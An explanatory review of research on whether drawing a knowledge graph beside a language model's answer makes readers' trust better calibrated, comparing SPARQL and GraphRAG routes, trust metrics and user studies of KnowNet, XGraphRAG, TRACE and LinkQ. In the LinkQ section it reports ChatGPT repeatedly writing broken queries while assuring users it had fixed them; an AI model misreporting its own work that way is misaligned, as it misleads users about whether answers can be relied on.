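# Showing a knowledge graph beside a language model's answer: does it make people's trust better founded?

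## Knowledge graphs, language-model answers and what trust means

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of nodes, which represent things, and links, which represent named relations between them. Organisations keep such graphs for films, medicines, software flaws, foods and many other subjects. In recent years developers have connected them to large language models. A person types a question in ordinary language, the system searches the graph, and the model writes the answer. Some of these systems also show part of the graph beside the answer so that the reader can see what the answer is based on.

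Designers hope that showing a knowledge graph beside an answer will make people's trust better founded, meaning that they believe the answer when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, though some of the disagreement arises only because they use "graph" and "trust" to mean several things.

### Triples

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, maintains a common format for the facts in a knowledge graph. Each fact is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) introduces the format with a few facts about a man named Bob, and four of them are enough here:

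- the Mona Lisa | was created by | Leonardo da Vinci
- Bob | is interested in | the Mona Lisa
- Bob | is a friend of | Alice
- the video "La Joconde à Washington" | is about | the Mona Lisa

A set of triples makes a graph in which subjects and objects are nodes and relations are directed links. The Mona Lisa is the subject of one triple and the object of two others, so its node connects Bob to Leonardo even though no single triple mentions both.

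Real knowledge graphs are too large to view whole. Wikidata, the largest open general-purpose one, holds around 20 billion triples on more than 120 million items, by the count in *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026). Any drawing therefore shows only a handful of nodes that a program selected.

The format also doesn't guarantee that a triple is true. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses FoodAtlas, a graph of foods, chemicals and diseases. Its builders extracted it automatically from more than 155,000 scientific papers, and automatic extraction makes mistakes. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents a graph whose facts come from a language model. Such a graph can organize a model's statements but doesn't provide an independent check on them, although on screen it looks as reliable as any other graph.

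### One question, two routes

Take a question that the four triples can answer: who is interested in paintings by Leonardo da Vinci?

On one route the model translates the question into SPARQL, the standard language for querying graphs of this kind. (The last finished version dates from 2013; W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is a draft of the next.) A simple SPARQL query is a set of triples with gaps in it. Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and the database finds every way of filling them that turns the pattern into triples it actually holds. Real queries need formal identifiers, such as Q12418, which is Wikidata's for the Mona Lisa. With plain labels in their place, the model might write:

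```
SELECT ?person
WHERE {
  ?person  <is interested in>  ?work .
  ?work    <was created by>    <Leonardo da Vinci> .
}
```

Only the Mona Lisa fits `?work`, since nothing else in the data has Leonardo as its creator, and then only Bob fits `?person`. The database returns one row, Bob. The model wrote the query and perhaps a sentence around the result, but the row comes from the stored facts, and the same query on the same data will return it every time.

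The question was about paintings, but the query doesn't restrict `?work` to paintings. A model might write a stricter query that does. On these four triples, the stricter query returns nothing, because none of them records that the Mona Lisa is a painting. A reader who sees the empty result may well conclude that nobody is interested in Leonardo's paintings.

Queries that look reasonable can also return very different answers on real graphs. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes a test question on DBpedia, a large public graph, that asks how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. The reference query returned 2,892. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a different query and got 1,116. DBpedia has two relations for genre, which cover overlapping sets of works, and using either is a fair reading of the question. Another attempt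 required each work to be of the type "novel" and returned 0, since few works in DBpedia carry that label.

In the TEXT2SPARQL challenge of May 2026, eight systems translated questions into SPARQL queries for DBpedia and for a private company's undocumented graph. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, report that their own system won, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.85 depending on the graph and the language. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a query returns wrong results or misses right ones.) The runners-up scored between 0.49 and 0.64. The winner ran on GPT-5.2, so newer models may do better, but users still need some way to spot a bad query.

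The other route is GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation), in which the system retrieves facts from the graph and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a model that answers only from its training and with one that receives separate passages of text. GraphRAG keeps the relations between facts, which should help when an answer depends on combining several of them. The name also refers to a particular method, described in *TRIAGE* (2026), that retrieves summaries of whole regions of a graph, but here it is used in the wider sense.

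The simplest form of the system, a baseline in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), turns the question and every triple into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It ranks the triples by how close their vectors are to the question's and adds the top few to the prompt as text. For the question about Leonardo, the triple on who created the Mona Lisa should rank high and the one on Bob's friendship with Alice low. The prompt then contains two useful facts, and the model writes something like "Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa, a painting by Leonardo da Vinci."

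No triple contains "a painting". The model learned that in training, so the gap in the data that made the stricter SPARQL query fail does no harm here. But the sentence now mixes a retrieved fact with one from training, which happens to be true in this case, and the reader cannot tell which is which.

Retrieval can fail as well. A bigger graph might hold hundreds of triples about Leonardo, and the triple about Bob, which never mentions Leonardo, could easily rank too low to be retrieved. The model might still produce a right answer by luck or from memory. *TRIAGE* points out that a score for the final answer alone cannot distinguish a sound path through the graph from a lucky guess.

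Working systems are more complicated than either sketch. The one that Lee and colleagues built rewrites the user's question to suit the graph and splits it into four to six smaller ones. It sends some of these to FoodAtlas and others to a language model with no access to the graph, then calls a model to combine the replies. A model also writes the query for the FoodAtlas step. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) likewise runs a model-written query, and it retrieves triples as well. The difference between the two routes is that the answer on the SPARQL route is the rows the database returns, whereas on the GraphRAG route it is prose the model writes with the facts available to it.

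### What an interface may draw

An interface could draw four different things for the question about Leonardo. Each might appear as a node-link diagram, with shapes for entities and lines for the relations between them.

A query graph shows how the system interpreted the question. Here, an empty node for the person is linked by "is interested in" to an empty node for the work, which is linked by "was created by" to Leonardo. A reader who knows the graph's labels could notice that the query doesn't restrict the work to paintings. The query graph contains no data yet, so it can't help the reader judge whether the data are true or complete.

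The retrieved facts are the triples that the system gave to the model. They might include irrelevant ones, such as the video about the Mona Lisa, and a plain drawing of them doesn't show which ones the model used. The reader may also have to make an inference. FoodAtlas has no direct links between foods and diseases, so an answer about oat bran and high cholesterol has to join two triples: oat bran contains linoleic acid, and linoleic acid is negatively correlated with hypercholesterolemia. The claim that eating oat bran helps is inferred from the two and isn't in either triple.

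The results are what the query found, in this case Bob and perhaps the Mona Lisa, as the work that connects him to Leonardo. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) tested LinkQ, a system that shows results by keeping the shape of the query graph and replacing each empty node with a table of matches. Seeing the results makes an absurd answer easy to notice, but a plausible wrong answer looks like any other.

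A reasoning graph has a different origin. Its nodes are steps in an argument or a calculation. For example, "Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa" and "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa" together support "Bob is interested in a painting by Leonardo". Graphionale, a tool built by Wang, Ma and colleagues (*GRAPHIONALE*, 2026), draws such steps as an argument map, with links for support and objection. It also shortens the text inside most nodes to a subject, a relation and an object, so a newcomer could easily mistake the map for a knowledge graph. However, a language model generates both the true and the false steps in the map, rather than drawing them from a store of facts.

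Some interfaces offer several of these at once. The *GPTKB 2.0* interface shows the agent's reasoning, the SPARQL query and the matched entries as separate items, so readers can at least tell them apart.

Evidence about one drawing may not apply to another, because each reveals different mistakes and requires different knowledge to read. Li and colleagues observed 14 practitioners using a system that drew both the query and its results. Those familiar with knowledge graphs spent much of their time on the query and the query graph, but none of the 14 used the drawing of results as their main view. A single verdict on "the graph" in that system would hide this difference.

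Findings about reasoning graphs are even harder to apply to knowledge graphs. Wang and colleagues' verbal tasks were logic puzzles, in which the question contains everything a reader needs to check a step. To check whether oat bran contains linoleic acid, the reader must already know the answer or open the paper. An experiment showing that a reasoning graph helps people catch a bad inference would therefore leave open whether a graph of retrieved facts helps them catch a false fact.

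### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

In research on automation, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) describes how this attitude guides people's use of machines too complex for them to understand fully. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Stated trust is the rating a person gives on a scale, often once, at the end of a session.

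Reliance is whether a person acts on the system's answer. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, need different measures, and that studies of explanations risk confusing them. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the system's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses a price of 100, sees the system's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of one half.

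People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe the opposite case, a user who trusts a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice.

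Even a perfect record of both would not show whether the trust was well founded. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that this also depends on whether the advice was accurate. Calibration is the match between reliance and correctness, so a well-calibrated reader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Many common measures don't capture this. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that counted how often people agreed with the system and eight that counted how often they switched to its answer. Neither count shows whether the system was right in those cases.

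Wang and colleagues use four measures that do take correctness into account:

- Appropriate trust = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all trials
- Over-trust = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers
- Under-trust = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers
- Error correction = wrong answers replaced by the right one ÷ all wrong answers

The names are a little misleading, since all four measure what people do, not how they feel. Raees and Papangelis call the two kinds of mistake over-reliance and under-reliance.

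Suppose three readers go through a system's 15 answers, 10 right and 5 wrong, the same split as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

| | Right answers accepted (of 10) | Wrong answers accepted (of 5) | Appropriate trust | Over-trust | Under-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 8 | 3 | 10/15 (67%) | 60% | 20% |
| Reader B | 10 | 5 | 10/15 (67%) | 100% | 0% |
| Reader C | 9 | 1 | 13/15 (87%) | 20% | 10% |

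Reader A accepts eight right answers and rejects two wrong ones, making ten sound decisions out of 15. Reader B accepts all 15 answers and also makes ten sound decisions. B trusts the system more than A does but is no better calibrated. A designer who measured only how often people accept answers, or a trust rating that rose with acceptance, would still prefer an interface that turned readers like A into readers like B. Reader C accepts ten answers, fewer than either A or B, and is by far the best calibrated of the three.

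Measuring only over-trust can mislead in the other direction. A reader who rejects all 15 answers has an over-trust of zero, an under-trust of 100% and an appropriate trust of 5/15. An interface with many warnings might push people towards rejecting everything and still look like a success in a study that counted only the wrong answers they accepted.

The table leaves out error correction because its counts do not determine the figure. When there are several other answers to choose from, someone who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. If C rejects four wrong answers and finds the right one in three of those cases, C's error correction is 3/5, or 60%, and C finishes with 12 correct answers, nine accepted and three found. B, who corrects nothing, finishes with ten.

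These measures also credit readers for accepting a right answer they had already worked out themselves, a weakness that Raees and Papangelis trace through the literature. Perhaps C already had seven of the nine accepted right answers before seeing the system's. Those seven show that C and the system agreed, but they don't show whether C can judge the system. The informative cases are the other three right answers, where C's own first answer was wrong. C switched in two of them and held out in one. Some researchers therefore report relative AI reliance, the share of such cases in which people switch to the right answer. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong system answer in which people keep their own. Both measures require the experimenter to ask for an answer before the system gives one, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review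 did.

The proportion of wrong answers matters too. Over-trust and under-trust describe a reader's habits, and appropriate trust mixes them in proportion to how often the system errs:

appropriate trust = 1 − (over-trust × share of answers that are wrong) − (under-trust × share that are right)

If the three readers keep their habits but use a better system, one that is wrong once in 15 answers, A's appropriate trust rises to about 77% and C's to about 89%. B, who still checks nothing, scores highest at 93%. Experimenters include many wrong answers because they need errors for people to catch. A display that raises appropriate trust under those conditions could lower it with a system that is nearly always right, if the display also makes people reject good answers. This comparison assumes that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If the one wrong answer concerns the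 dose of a drug, C's habit of occasionally rejecting a right answer may be worthwhile.

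## The view that showing the graph makes answers more trustworthy

Advocates of graph displays hope to produce more readers like C, who accepts right answers and catches wrong ones. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. The facts in the answer come from a curated store and not from the model's memory.
2. Each fact is a separate triple, so a reader can inspect it on its own and look up its source.
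3. A drawing shows how the facts connect, which prose tends to hide.
4. A reader can therefore check the answer and trust it for a good reason.

A language model stores what it learned in training as numbers, and nobody can look through them to find where a claim came from. *KNOWNET* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason for connecting models to knowledge graphs, whose contents people can read, check and update.

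Checking facts one at a time helps because an answer can be partly right. Someone who reads only that oat bran helps with high cholesterol has to accept or reject the whole claim. If they can also see the two triples from FoodAtlas, they can look up the paper on what oat bran contains and the paper on linoleic acid and cholesterol, and find out which is weaker.

The argument for showing a graph is that text presents facts one after another, while the facts in most subjects connect in several directions. Yan and colleagues give the example of vitamin D, which has several forms, sources and roles in the body, some of them connected to each other. A graph can also expose gaps. If a fluent paragraph moves between two claims without a fact that connects them, the graph would show two nodes with no link between them. Yan and colleagues add that a graph should be easy to absorb because people think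 by connecting symbols, much as a graph does. They take that idea from a classic model of cognition and don't test it.

If this view is right, showing the graph should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others. A reader who opens the paper behind a link and finds that it doesn't support the claim should trust the answer less. The graph should therefore reduce over-trust without increasing under-trust. This is a much stronger claim than saying that people will like the display or feel reassured by it.

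### Vendors and practitioners

Companies that sell graph software usually make the weaker claim, which is about what the software makes available to readers. Neo4j, a graph database company, promises customers "full transparency" about the sources and logic behind every response. Graphwise, which sells GraphRAG software, describes the graph as "a source of truth". At Neo4j's 2024 conference, a developer advocate for the data company Diffbot offered "transparent information paths" (Chen (2024), in *Enhance LLM Applications' Trustworthiness and Explainability*). None of these statements comes with a test of how readers use what they are shown.

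In *5 ways graph visualization enhances GraphRAG*, Williams (2026) writes that answers become "vastly more trusted" if a drawing can show users why the answers are correct. Williams is chief product officer at Cambridge Intelligence, which makes graph-drawing tools. The article describes a demonstration the company built about films, and reports no test with users. When asked for Christopher Nolan's most recent film, the demonstration draws all of Nolan's films around the answer, and Williams says this wider context makes the viewer more confident.

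The same display gave 2025 as the release year of *Interstellar*. The team noticed the error, clicked through to the underlying data and found that a single node covered both the original 2014 release and a later re-release. This is a good example for advocates, since a one-line answer would have hidden the fault. But the team already knew roughly when the film came out. A viewer who didn't would have had little reason to click, and the display might have made them more confident in the wrong date.

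Some practitioners, as well as vendors, want the graph shown. For *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants in Exploring, Analyzing, and Visualizing Knowledge Graphs*, Li, Appleby and Suh (2024) asked 20 professionals who worked with knowledge graphs and language models what they would want from a system that combined the two. Eleven wanted visualisations that would justify the model's output. One asked for links between the words of an answer and the nodes they came from, to avoid mistaking something the model made up for a fact in the graph. Another wanted the system to mark which information came from the graph and which from the model's own knowledge. In the answer about Bob, such a mark would have shown that "a painting" came from the model.

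The participants recognized that graphs have limits. Three worried that poor data in the graph would lead to poor answers, and one of them said there was often "a lot of junk" in it. Ten said that the best format depended on how much data there was. One of the ten preferred text for a few facts, a graph for a moderate number and a table for more.

The study records what some experts wanted in early 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Twelve of the 20 experts worked at the same research centre, and only nine gave interviews, while the rest answered a written survey. The researchers, who went on to build LinkQ, also told everyone at the start that they planned to build a visual interface, which may have encouraged people to ask for visualisations. Even if experts want a display that justifies answers, they may not be able to judge answers with one.

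*Semantic Bundling* (2026) builds on the idea by putting the graph "in front as the analytic surface" instead of leaving it behind a text interface, and it keeps the model's results traceable to evidence. Three earlier systems illustrate the argument more fully, and their developers tested each one with people. All three display knowledge graphs, and XGraphRAG also shows reasoning steps.

### Matching an answer to outside evidence

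Yan and colleagues built KnowNet, which answers questions about dietary supplements and Alzheimer's disease. It reverses the usual order of GraphRAG by having GPT-4 write the answer first and then comparing that answer with a knowledge graph.

As GPT-4 writes, it marks the most important triple in each sentence. KnowNet turns the names in the triple into vectors and finds the closest nodes in ADInt, a graph that the team had extracted from about 754,000 pieces of biomedical literature. It then searches for a path of one or two links between those nodes. The triple appears in a node-link diagram with one of three labels:

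- **Support** means that ADInt has a direct link between the two things, with a relation close enough in meaning to the one in the answer.
- **Relevant** means that ADInt has a direct link with a similar but different relation, or only a two-link path.
- **Unsure** means that KnowNet found neither, and the link appears as a dashed line.

Clicking a label opens a list of the papers behind it. The reader can therefore see at a glance which parts of an answer have evidence, and then read that evidence.

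One of Yan and colleagues' own examples shows how much depends on that second step. A user asked whether procaine, a local anaesthetic, can slow the progression of Alzheimer's disease, and GPT-4 replied that it "may have potential benefits". KnowNet matched this to the triple "procaine | prevents | Alzheimer's disease" and labelled it "support". But slowing a disease and preventing it are different relations, and Yan and colleagues use this same pair to illustrate when the label should be "relevant". Someone who looked only at the graph would have seen a stronger claim than GPT-4 had made, marked as supported.

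In another example, GPT-4 said that doctors also use rivastigmine, an Alzheimer's drug, to treat dementia in Parkinson's disease. ADInt had no direct link for this, only a path through Alzheimer's disease, which can occur together with Parkinson's dementia. The user decided that the path did not verify the claim and suspected that GPT-4 was wrong. But GPT-4 was right, since American regulators approved rivastigmine for Parkinson's dementia in 2006. The user read the graph sensibly, but it was incomplete, and inspecting it moved the user towards rejecting a correct answer.

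Small differences in wording cause similar trouble. ADInt held evidence on "Ginkgo biloba extract", but GPT-4 wrote "Ginkgo biloba", which matched a different node, so KnowNet labelled the claim "unsure" despite that evidence. Yan and colleagues warn that a claim missing from the graph isn't necessarily false. Readers would have to remember this every time they saw a dashed line.

In the first part of the evaluation, three health-informatics experts, all co-authors of the paper, worked through 15 cases. In the second, two outside experts each spent about an hour with the system, watching a demonstration, going through two prepared cases, exploring freely for 15 minutes and discussing what they thought.

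Both outside experts found KnowNet easy to use and said that its links to the literature could change their minds about using AI tools at work. They found GPT-4's plain answers to the same questions long and repetitive. GPT-4 listed more than ten factors for one question, while KnowNet typically gave two or three, so the experts may have preferred the shorter answers as much as the graph. One expert said that GPT-4's cautious phrasing made it "less useful". In the procaine case, the graph left out that caution, which was the part of the answer a reader most needed.

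KnowNet's evaluation had no comparison group, included no deliberately wrong answers to test whether the experts would catch them, and didn't measure trust or reliance. It shows that a few specialists liked having evidence easily available, which is useful for a designer to know, but it doesn't establish whether the graph made their trust better calibrated.

### Tracing an answer back through retrieval

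KnowNet helps a reader who wants to check a claim, while XGraphRAG (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025; not the Graphionale team) is for developers who want to know why a system went wrong. It works with Microsoft's version of GraphRAG, in which a language model reads a collection of documents, extracts entities and relations from each passage, merges duplicates and writes summaries of related groups. Building and querying such a graph can take thousands of calls to the model, and an error in any of them may affect an answer much later.

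To investigate an answer, the developer enters the question, the right answer and the facts that support it. A language model reconstructs two chains of reasoning, one leading to the system's answer and one to the right answer. XGraphRAG displays them side by side, with the entities, relations or summaries used at each step. The developer can then look for items that the system should have retrieved but didn't, and for items that led it to the wrong answer. Each item links back to the source passage and to the model call that processed it.

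Wang, Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with a question that asked which body had focused on illegal content about the Israel-Hamas conflict and was also enforcing several digital laws. The right answer was the European Commission, but the system answered "Meta". The trace showed that the graph contained a node for the Commission but no link from it to Israel or Hamas. The model had failed to extract that relation because the source passage changed subject and used pronouns. It also failed to extract a plain statement in another passage that the Commission was enforcing two of the laws.

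The example supports the idea that people can find errors by tracing facts to their sources, but it also weakens the first step of the argument. The documents were correct, but the language model that built the graph made an error. Someone who saw only the retrieved facts would have seen Meta connected to the digital laws, with no sign that anything was missing.

Wang, Pan and colleagues recruited 14 engineers and other experts in retrieval systems, who each used both XGraphRAG and Kotaemon, a popular open-source tool, in random order. The six tasks included finding contradictions in an answer, locating information missing from the graph and explaining why the model had failed to extract a relation. Participants were significantly faster and more accurate with XGraphRAG, with p-values for the six tasks ranging from 0.00012 to 0.012. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this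 large if the tools were equal. Participants rated XGraphRAG 4.58 out of 5 for usefulness but only 3.53 for ease of learning.

This is the only one of the three evaluations with a proper comparison, but it didn't compare a graph with text. Kotaemon also draws the retrieved entities and relations, and it lets users click through to the passages they came from. It leaves out other parts of the trace. For example, users can't examine the model's behaviour while it builds the graph, and one of the tasks was about that behaviour. The result therefore shows that a full trace helps engineers more than a partial one.

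One participant said that Kotaemon's graphs of retrieved results left a gap that made them reluctant to trust the model's answers, and that XGraphRAG restored their confidence. This supports the case for tracing but not for simply displaying a graph, since the participant had already seen Kotaemon's graphs and was still reluctant to trust the answers.

The study included wrong answers, but the engineers knew that something was wrong and had the right answer available. In one task, they also learned in advance which entity the system had failed to retrieve. An ordinary reader has none of this information and must first suspect that an answer is wrong, so the study can show how well people explain a known error but not how often they would notice one.

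### Drawing the path to an answer

TRACE comes closest to testing the argument on people who have to judge an answer for themselves. Ramkumar (2025) designed it for people with no training in graphs and describes it in *An Interactive Visual Paradigm for Knowledge Graph Question-Answering*, an MIT master's thesis.

TRACE first shows the user an overview of a large general-knowledge graph. It divides the graph into 500 groups of closely connected entities, with about 2,100 in each, and draws each group as a dot. A language model writes a short title and description for each group, and groups with similar contents appear near each other. Hovering over a dot shows some of the group's triples, and clicking on it generates a sample question.

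When the user asks a question, a language model breaks it into a chain of relations. For "the brother of the man who discovered gravity", the chain would be "discovered" followed by "brother of". A separate program finds a path through the graph that fits the chain. TRACE draws this path in thick green lines within a network limited to 50 entities to keep the drawing readable. The user can follow the green line from the start of the question to the answer and check every link.

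Ramkumar asked 12 people at MIT, five undergraduates and seven postgraduates, to answer six questions with TRACE. The answers lay one, two or three links away. Half of the paths were right and half were wrong, so the participants had to verify some and find fault with others. Combining the accuracy rates that Ramkumar reports for the two groups gives these totals:

| Links in the path | Correct responses when the path was right | Correct responses when the path was wrong |
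|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Two | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Three | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Participants did well when the path was right. When it was wrong, they failed in 12 of 36 cases, and when the wrong path had three links, they failed half the time. If each failure meant accepting the wrong answer, over-trust was 33% and under-trust about 6%. These figures are rough. The thesis's appendix lists every participant's responses, and on the most natural reading, participants caught 19 wrong paths, not the 24 implied by the summary. That would put over-trust at 47%.

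Participants also rated how useful they found each highlighted path, from 1 to 5. Right paths averaged 4.24 and wrong ones 3.88. For questions with one link, the gap was smaller, with wrong paths at about 4.6 and right ones between 4.7 and 4.8. Wrong paths should be much less useful than right ones, unless people were rating how clear the drawing looked. Some comments suggest that they were. One participant who missed an error described the path as having clear edges. Another caught an error, pointing out that a path should have ended at Henry VIII, not at England.

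Ramkumar acknowledges that the group was small and technically trained, and people with less experience of graphs might well do worse. Participants also saw a higher share of wrong paths than users normally would. In a separate test of 500 questions, TRACE's paths led to the right answer 71% of the time. Ramkumar says that visible paths foster trust, but the study's questions covered ease and usefulness, not trust. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether participants would have caught more or fewer errors with a list of the same facts.

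### Which steps the evaluations tested

The evaluations mostly rest on the assumption that the facts come from a reliable store. But GPT-4 generates KnowNet's answers from what it learned in training, and the graph is used only afterwards. The graphs behind KnowNet and XGraphRAG were both extracted automatically, so they are hardly "curated". Ramkumar measured how often TRACE's paths were right, but that tests the system's accuracy, not whether readers can tell which paths are right.

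Inspecting facts one by one has better support. The XGraphRAG study shows that engineers can trace an error to its source when they have good tools, know that there is an error and have the right answer to compare with. None of the three evaluations measured whether other people would inspect the facts unprompted.

No evaluation tested whether people notice relations in a graph that they miss in prose. That would require showing the same facts to one group as a graph and to another as text. The two outside experts who compared KnowNet with GPT-4 saw answers that differed in length and content as well as format, and XGraphRAG's engineers had graphs in both conditions.

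The conclusion is that readers can check an answer and so trust it for good reason, but only the TRACE study asked people to judge a mixture of right and wrong answers. Its 12 participants missed at least a third of the wrong answers, even with the path highlighted in green. The study can't show whether the highlighting helped them catch the others or led them to accept the ones they missed.

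## The view that showing the graph makes people believe wrong answers

Some researchers suspect that showing a graph can lead people to accept a wrong answer. Most of the direct evidence comes from LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to turn questions into knowledge-graph queries and then draws the query and its results. LinkQ's developers designed the drawings to help users catch the model's mistakes, but after watching 14 practitioners use the system, they concluded that the drawings had probably made people too trusting.

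Li and colleagues had changed their minds. In *LinkQ*, Li, Appleby and Suh (2024) showed an early version of the system to five data scientists, two of whom had helped to design it. All five said that knowing the displays came from the knowledge graph gave them confidence in the model's queries, and the paper reported this as a success. The 2025 study included questions that the system tended to get wrong, and the same kind of confidence then seemed much less desirable.

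### How LinkQ answers a question

Language models are bad at remembering the identifiers that real queries need. When the LinkQ team asked ChatGPT for a query about gold medallists at the 2020 Summer Olympics, it wrote three failing queries in a row, all with wrong identifiers, while assuring them that it had corrected its earlier mistakes. LinkQ therefore makes the model look identifiers up. It works in four stages:

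1. Question refinement: the model helps the user turn a vague question into one the graph can answer. If someone asks for interesting things about cats, it suggests properties that the graph might record.
2. Graph exploration: the model searches for the things named in the question, requests the relations each one has, and follows links between them. For a question about the box office total of *The Godfather*, it has to pick the film and not the books.
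3. Query generation: the model writes a SPARQL query with the identifiers it found. The user can inspect and edit the query before running it.
4. Results summary: the database runs the query, LinkQ displays the rows, and the model writes a short summary of them.

A mistake can enter at any stage, and LinkQ has five displays meant to expose it:

- The state diagram is a flow chart of the four stages. It highlights the step that the system has reached.
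- The query editor contains the SPARQL code, with the model's comments on what each part does.
- The entity-relation table lists every identifier in the query with a plain name and a description taken from the graph.
- The query structure graph is a query graph, with known things in blue and unknowns in orange.
- The results graph fills in the query graph's unknowns with tables of matches.

Users also see an ordinary table of results, and a caution icon marks the places where the model's own text may be wrong.

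Of the five displays, only the results graph shows facts retrieved from the knowledge graph. The entity-relation table can reveal that the model chose the wrong *Godfather*, and the query graph can reveal a missing condition. The state diagram shows the same steps whether the model picks the right film or the wrong one, so it is of very little help in judging a particular answer.

### How often LinkQ was right

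Before the user study, the team tested LinkQ on 120 questions about Wikidata, 24 of each of five types. LinkQ ran on GPT-4, and the comparison was GPT-4 without LinkQ's lookups. Li and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Type of question | Example | LinkQ | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Which of two basketball players has won more MVP awards? | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
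| Yes/no | Was John Adams the second American president? | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| Generic | When did Marie Curie win the chemistry Nobel? | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 8 of 24 (33.3%) |
| Multi-hop | Where was the 2002 literature laureate born? | 18 of 24 (75.0%) | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| Intersection | Which member of a certain band is Mark Wahlberg's brother? | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
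| All | | 93 of 120 (77.5%) | 33 of 120 (27.5%) |

The gap is large, but GPT-4's low scores mostly show that it couldn't produce working queries on its own. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) explains that the comparison model had to write a Wikidata query without help, rather than answer from memory. GPT-4 could probably have given the year of Curie's prize if asked directly. The team also counted a question as correct if any one of three attempts succeeded, so a user who asked once would have seen more errors than the table shows.

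These results are for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Newer models write better queries, although the winner of the 2026 TEXT2SPARQL challenge still fell well short of a perfect score. The version of LinkQ that people in the study used failed on about a quarter of such questions even with three attempts, and on nearly half of the intersection questions.

The same workshop paper describes a demonstration with two cybersecurity experts on BRON, a knowledge graph that connects attackers, their techniques and known software flaws. In the demonstration, LinkQ never invented query results, but it sometimes reported that the graph had no data when the data existed, usually because the model had not explored the graph enough to find the structure the query needed. The two experts knew BRON well and could often steer LinkQ to a correct query. Someone who didn't know BRON would have had trouble recognizing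 that an empty result was a mistake.

### What the 14 practitioners did

All 14 participants in the main study worked in AI, machine learning or data science with a focus on cybersecurity, and all had some experience with both knowledge graphs and language models. Eight rated themselves as experts on knowledge graphs, two were familiar with them and four had little experience. Three of the 14 had taken part in LinkQ's early design.

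Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants worked first with Wikidata and then with BRON, which only three of them had used before. The Wikidata questions included some that LinkQ usually got right and some that it usually got wrong. Other tasks, such as preparing a report on what recent Best Picture winners have in common, had no correct answer.

The researchers warned participants that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, and demonstrated this with a question about the Harry Potter series that they knew would return something unexpected. They said they would not grade anyone on correctness, and asked participants to think aloud and describe how confident they were in each answer.

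People checked the answers in different ways. Seven followed links to sources. For example, when LinkQ answered a question about where the 2019 Wimbledon men's champion was born with Novak Djokovic's birthplace, they opened the page about him, confirmed that he had won that year, and checked where he was born. Five cross-checked an answer by asking LinkQ about related facts. When it named Fergie as the member of the Black Eyed Peas who appeared in the film *Poseidon*, they asked whether she had been in the band and who else was in the cast. This second method uses the same system and graph, so it could miss a false fact in the data, but it should expose many bad queries.

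Four participants accepted answers without trying to verify them. One admitted to not knowing whether an answer was right, but decided, "it says it is. So that must be the answer." Participants did this more often with BRON, a graph that most of them had never used, where they felt they didn't know enough to judge. (The three counts add up to 16, so some people must have used more than one approach.)

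### Explaining away a wrong answer

The most worrying cases involved people who noticed that something was odd. LinkQ's answer to one participant was that *Gladiator* had won Best Picture in 2023. The participant remembered that the film was old, which should have been enough to reject the answer, but also recalled that a sequel had come out recently and suggested that perhaps this was when it won. The original film won the award in 2001, and the sequel didn't reach cinemas until late 2024.

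Another participant searched BRON for vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, and LinkQ wrongly returned nothing because the query was bad. The participant thought the empty result made sense because Chrome has a lot of support behind it and so "probably doesn't have any vulnerabilities". Public catalogues list many flaws in Chrome, as they do for any large browser.

These cases show that warnings and domain knowledge don't always protect people. They show less about what the displays contributed, since neither participant mentions a display in the quoted remarks. Li and colleagues do report that participants often gave the visualisations, together with the model's explanations, as their reasons for believing false answers. But the paper doesn't include how many wrong answers each person saw or accepted, so nobody can calculate an over-trust rate from it.

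### The displays that gave people confidence

Participants liked the state diagram best by far. They said it "shed light" on what the model was doing, and that watching it was more engaging than waiting for a result. Some wanted one in every tool built on a language model. Li and colleagues suspect it was also the biggest cause of over-trust, because watching the model go through the steps tended to convince people that it was doing each one correctly.

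The query graph had a similar effect on participants with a lot of knowledge graph experience. They studied it carefully, especially when working with BRON, and generally believed the answer if the query looked reasonable. One participant approved a query's structure and, before running it, said he was certain the answer would be correct.

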